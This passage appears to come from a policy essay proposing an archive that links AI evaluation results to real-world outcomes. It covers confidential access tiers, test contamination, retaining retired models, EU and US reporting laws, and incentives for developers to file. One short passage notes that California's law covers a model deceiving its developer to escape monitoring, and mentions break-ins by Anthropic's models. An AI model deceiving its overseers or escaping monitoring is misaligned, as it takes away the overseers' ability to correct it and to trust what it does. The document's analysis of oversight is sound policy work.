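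A developer could still cheat by filing hashes of twenty different predictions and revealing only the one that came true. The archive should accept only one prediction per outcome or require developers to reveal all their predictions by a fixed date.

Permanent storage needs an exception for personal data, because European law can entitle people to have their data erased. The archive could delete a conversation but keep its identifier, its score and a note of why it was deleted. Later analysts couldn't regrade the deleted conversations, but they could still count how many were missing.

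### Who may read what

Most users of the archive wouldn't need its most sensitive contents. The index, overall scores, predictions and outcome counts could be public. Registered researchers could read ordinary responses if they agreed not to redistribute them or train models on them. Researchers studying personal conversations, dangerous answers or unpatched weaknesses in a developer's monitoring would have to submit their analysis code and receive only the results.

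NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes research that could help with that tier. CAISI is working with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for computing across organisations, on ways to run evaluations while keeping the data, the model or the benchmark confidential. The FDA's Sentinel system already does something similar by sending programs to the organisations that hold medical records. In an AI evaluation, however, the program may contain a secret test, and the party running it may own the model being tested.

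Returning only summary figures doesn't guarantee privacy. Suppose an analyst asks how many harmful replies the hospitals received in total, then asks for the total without one hospital. Subtracting the second answer from the first gives that hospital's figure. The keeper therefore has to withhold small counts and look for combinations of questions that reveal them.

Someone also has to decide which researchers may use the archive. If developers can reject individual researchers, they may keep out their sharpest critics. It would be better for the archive's keeper to apply published criteria and record every refusal. Developers could still object on security grounds, but they would have to make their case to someone who doesn't benefit from keeping the critic out.

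### Keeping test items private

A full log contains the test's questions and often their answers. If it becomes public, a developer may collect it with other web pages and train the next model on it, perhaps without noticing. The CORE-Bench leaderboard encrypts its logs for download, which stops automated collection but not a determined person. Evaluators can also put a distinctive string in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data, but this works only if developers look for the string.

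*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes that a shared archive also record each item's usage history, release status and any reports of contamination. A researcher could then exclude items that a particular developer might have seen. An item sent to one company's servers may still be a good test of another company's model.

A neutral host can keep items private for longer. In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation programme, or AITE, which runs tests on data that it doesn't release. According to its road map (NIST (2026)), data providers can submit an original dataset with a meaningful task and receive careful measurements of how leading models do on it. Model providers can submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same data.

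The programme began with three tests, covering quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and results from one model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tests, and will publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty. NIST's *FAQs* say it will protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. They also warn that models may not perform similarly on new data and tasks, because the programme still has so few datasets and tasks.

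AITE addresses contamination well, but participation is voluntary and the road map doesn't include a way to collect outcomes from use. The data providers could collect these. For example, a hospital that supplies a genomics dataset and then adopts one of the tested models could compare the model's AITE score with its later results on patients.

Secret items can also become less useful without leaking. Suppose a developer submits 100 versions of a model to a 500-item test, and each has a true success rate of 50%. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 56% by luck alone. A host should therefore limit the number of submissions and publish how many each developer made.

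It is also hard to protect both the test items and the model when the model is too valuable to hand over. If a tester sends the items to a developer's online service, their secrecy depends on what the developer does with its logs. If the developer moves the model to the tester's computers instead, the tester has to prevent its theft. The research by CAISI and OpenMined is partly meant to reduce this tradeoff.

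### Why retired models matter

Logs record what a model did, but researchers can answer some questions only by running it again. When a new scaffold doubles a current model's score, they will want to know whether older models had the same hidden ability. If an old model caused an unexpected harm, they may want to check whether a better test would have predicted it. They can do neither if the developer has deleted the model.

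Evaluators can also use old models to link two versions of a test without reusing secret items. Many graders are language models, so developers need to keep those as well.

A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which costs roughly $50 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Running it costs far more. The developer also has to preserve the software that served it, the standing instructions and the safeguards. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This makes reruns possible but doesn't give outsiders a right to request them.

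Developers could keep their retired models and agree to run a limited number of approved tests on them each year. They don't need to hand the models to an archive, which would create another target for thieves. The agreement should include withheld models and any checkpoint that an outside tester evaluated, because the released version may behave differently.

### What the law already requires

European and American laws require some developers to produce parts of this record. Stein and colleagues cite Articles 72 and 73 of the EU's AI Act as examples of mandatory reporting after deployment. Both apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and access to public benefits.

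Article 72 requires the provider of such a system to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on its performance throughout its lifetime. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights. An amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

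These duties could produce records that link a test to an outcome. A provider's technical file must contain dated test logs and its monitoring plan, so the two may be stored together. But no article requires a predicted failure rate, and incident reports don't have to include how much the system was used. A system's automatic logs must be kept for at least six months, but a benefits appeal may take longer than that. The technical file also stays with the provider unless an authority asks for it.

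General-purpose models come under separate rules, and developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report before release, with its test results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The report must also describe foreseeable conditions in which those reasons would no longer hold, a description that is fairly close to a checkable prediction.

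The code calls for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, though the AI Office can ask for more. For a test with 1,000 items, five samples are half of one percent. Developers must keep their safety documentation for at least ten years after release and their incident records for at least five. They must also monitor models in use, report serious incidents and update the Model Report when its reasoning no longer holds.

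The code also requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that their results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. A developer can support this by describing how the test environment differs from the real one, which is useful but doesn't involve comparing the results with outcomes.

Of the laws and codes discussed here, this code comes closest to producing validation evidence for frontier models, because the AI Office receives both the test results and the incident reports. The office could link them by adding a few fields to its reporting forms for the predicted rate, the period, the exposure and the exact version deployed. Outsiders would still see only summaries. Developers can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025.

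California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. An archive would benefit greatly from the law's redaction rule, which requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can and to keep the unredacted version for five years.

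The law probably won't produce many linked pairs, because its definition of an incident is narrow. It covers, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-ins by Anthropic's models probably wouldn't count, since they injured nobody and the models weren't deceiving Anthropic. The state will also anonymise and aggregate incidents in its annual summaries, so readers can't match an incident to a model's tests.

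New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Faster reports help people respond to an incident, but they don't connect it to an earlier test. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was better for this purpose because it would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to replicate the procedure, for as long as the model was in use and five years afterwards. The governor and legislature then agreed on amendments based on California's law, which has no such requirement.

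### Why a developer might not file

A lawyer could reasonably advise a developer to put as little as possible in the archive. If a user is harmed, an archived test that showed the same failure may become evidence that the company knew of the danger. A detailed log can also reveal how the company trains, prompts or monitors its models.

Stein and colleagues add that users expect their conversations to be private, and that competitors may learn where to look for customers even from figures on which industries use a model. They also ask who will pay, since industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives. The developer bears most of the cost of the archive, which benefits everyone who uses it.

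Reputation may be the hardest obstacle. A developer that searches more thoroughly for failures will report more of them and may seem more dangerous than a careless rival.

Economists argue that companies should find it hard to withhold test results. If customers know that every company has results, they will suspect any company that hides them. The company with the best results therefore publishes, then the next best does so to avoid looking worse than it is, and eventually only the worst has anything to gain from silence. This requires customers to know that the results exist and be able to compare them. Neither is generally true of AI evaluations, but a public list of planned tests and a common reporting format would make both more likely.

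### Getting developers to contribute

Confidential filing would ease worries about trade secrets and reputation, but it would also make the archive less useful to outsiders. A time limit on confidentiality seems a fair compromise. For example, a company could keep a log sealed for two years, while the index immediately showed that the log existed and what type of test it came from.

Legal protection would address liability, and US aviation has had such a scheme since the 1970s. Pilots and others report safety problems to NASA, which removes identifying details. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if it is reported within ten days. Pilots are probably more willing to report to NASA because it doesn't regulate them.

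The scheme would be harder to copy for AI. Pilots who report are protected from a penalty, but AI developers face few penalties that a regulator could waive. They mainly fear lawsuits, and protecting them from all lawsuits would be too generous. US patient-safety law is a better model because it shields the reports that hospitals prepare for safety organisations but leaves the original medical records available to courts. A similar law for AI could protect the analysis a developer files while still letting an injured user demand the underlying logs.

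Governments could instead require contributions. Stein and colleagues note that voluntary arrangements are more flexible but may give a biased picture, since the companies that share most may differ from the rest. They cite a 2017 British law that lets the national statistics office compel businesses to answer specific surveys. With a similar power, a government could collect exposure figures from every large developer at once, so no company would look worse merely for answering.

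Making approval conditional on filing with the archive would be the strongest incentive, since a developer has the most reason to cooperate before it can sell. But most general-purpose models need no approval before release, and creating an approval system is a much larger decision than creating an archive. A regulator would also need staff who can judge whether a filing is complete rather than merely long.

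Procurement is an easier place to start. A government agency could refuse to buy an AI system unless the developer files its test record, sends a version code with each response and lets the agency add outcomes. This would reach only companies that want government business, and the evidence would come mainly from office work. But it would produce linked records without a new law, and other large buyers could copy the contract.

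Whoever sets the condition should reward developers for filing complete records, whatever the results. If an agency excludes every developer that reports a high failure rate, developers will choose easier tests or search less thoroughly for failures. The agency can still reject a dangerous product, but it should treat a developer that predicted 20 errors per 10,000 drafts and had 22 as more reliable than one that predicted 2 and never counted its errors.
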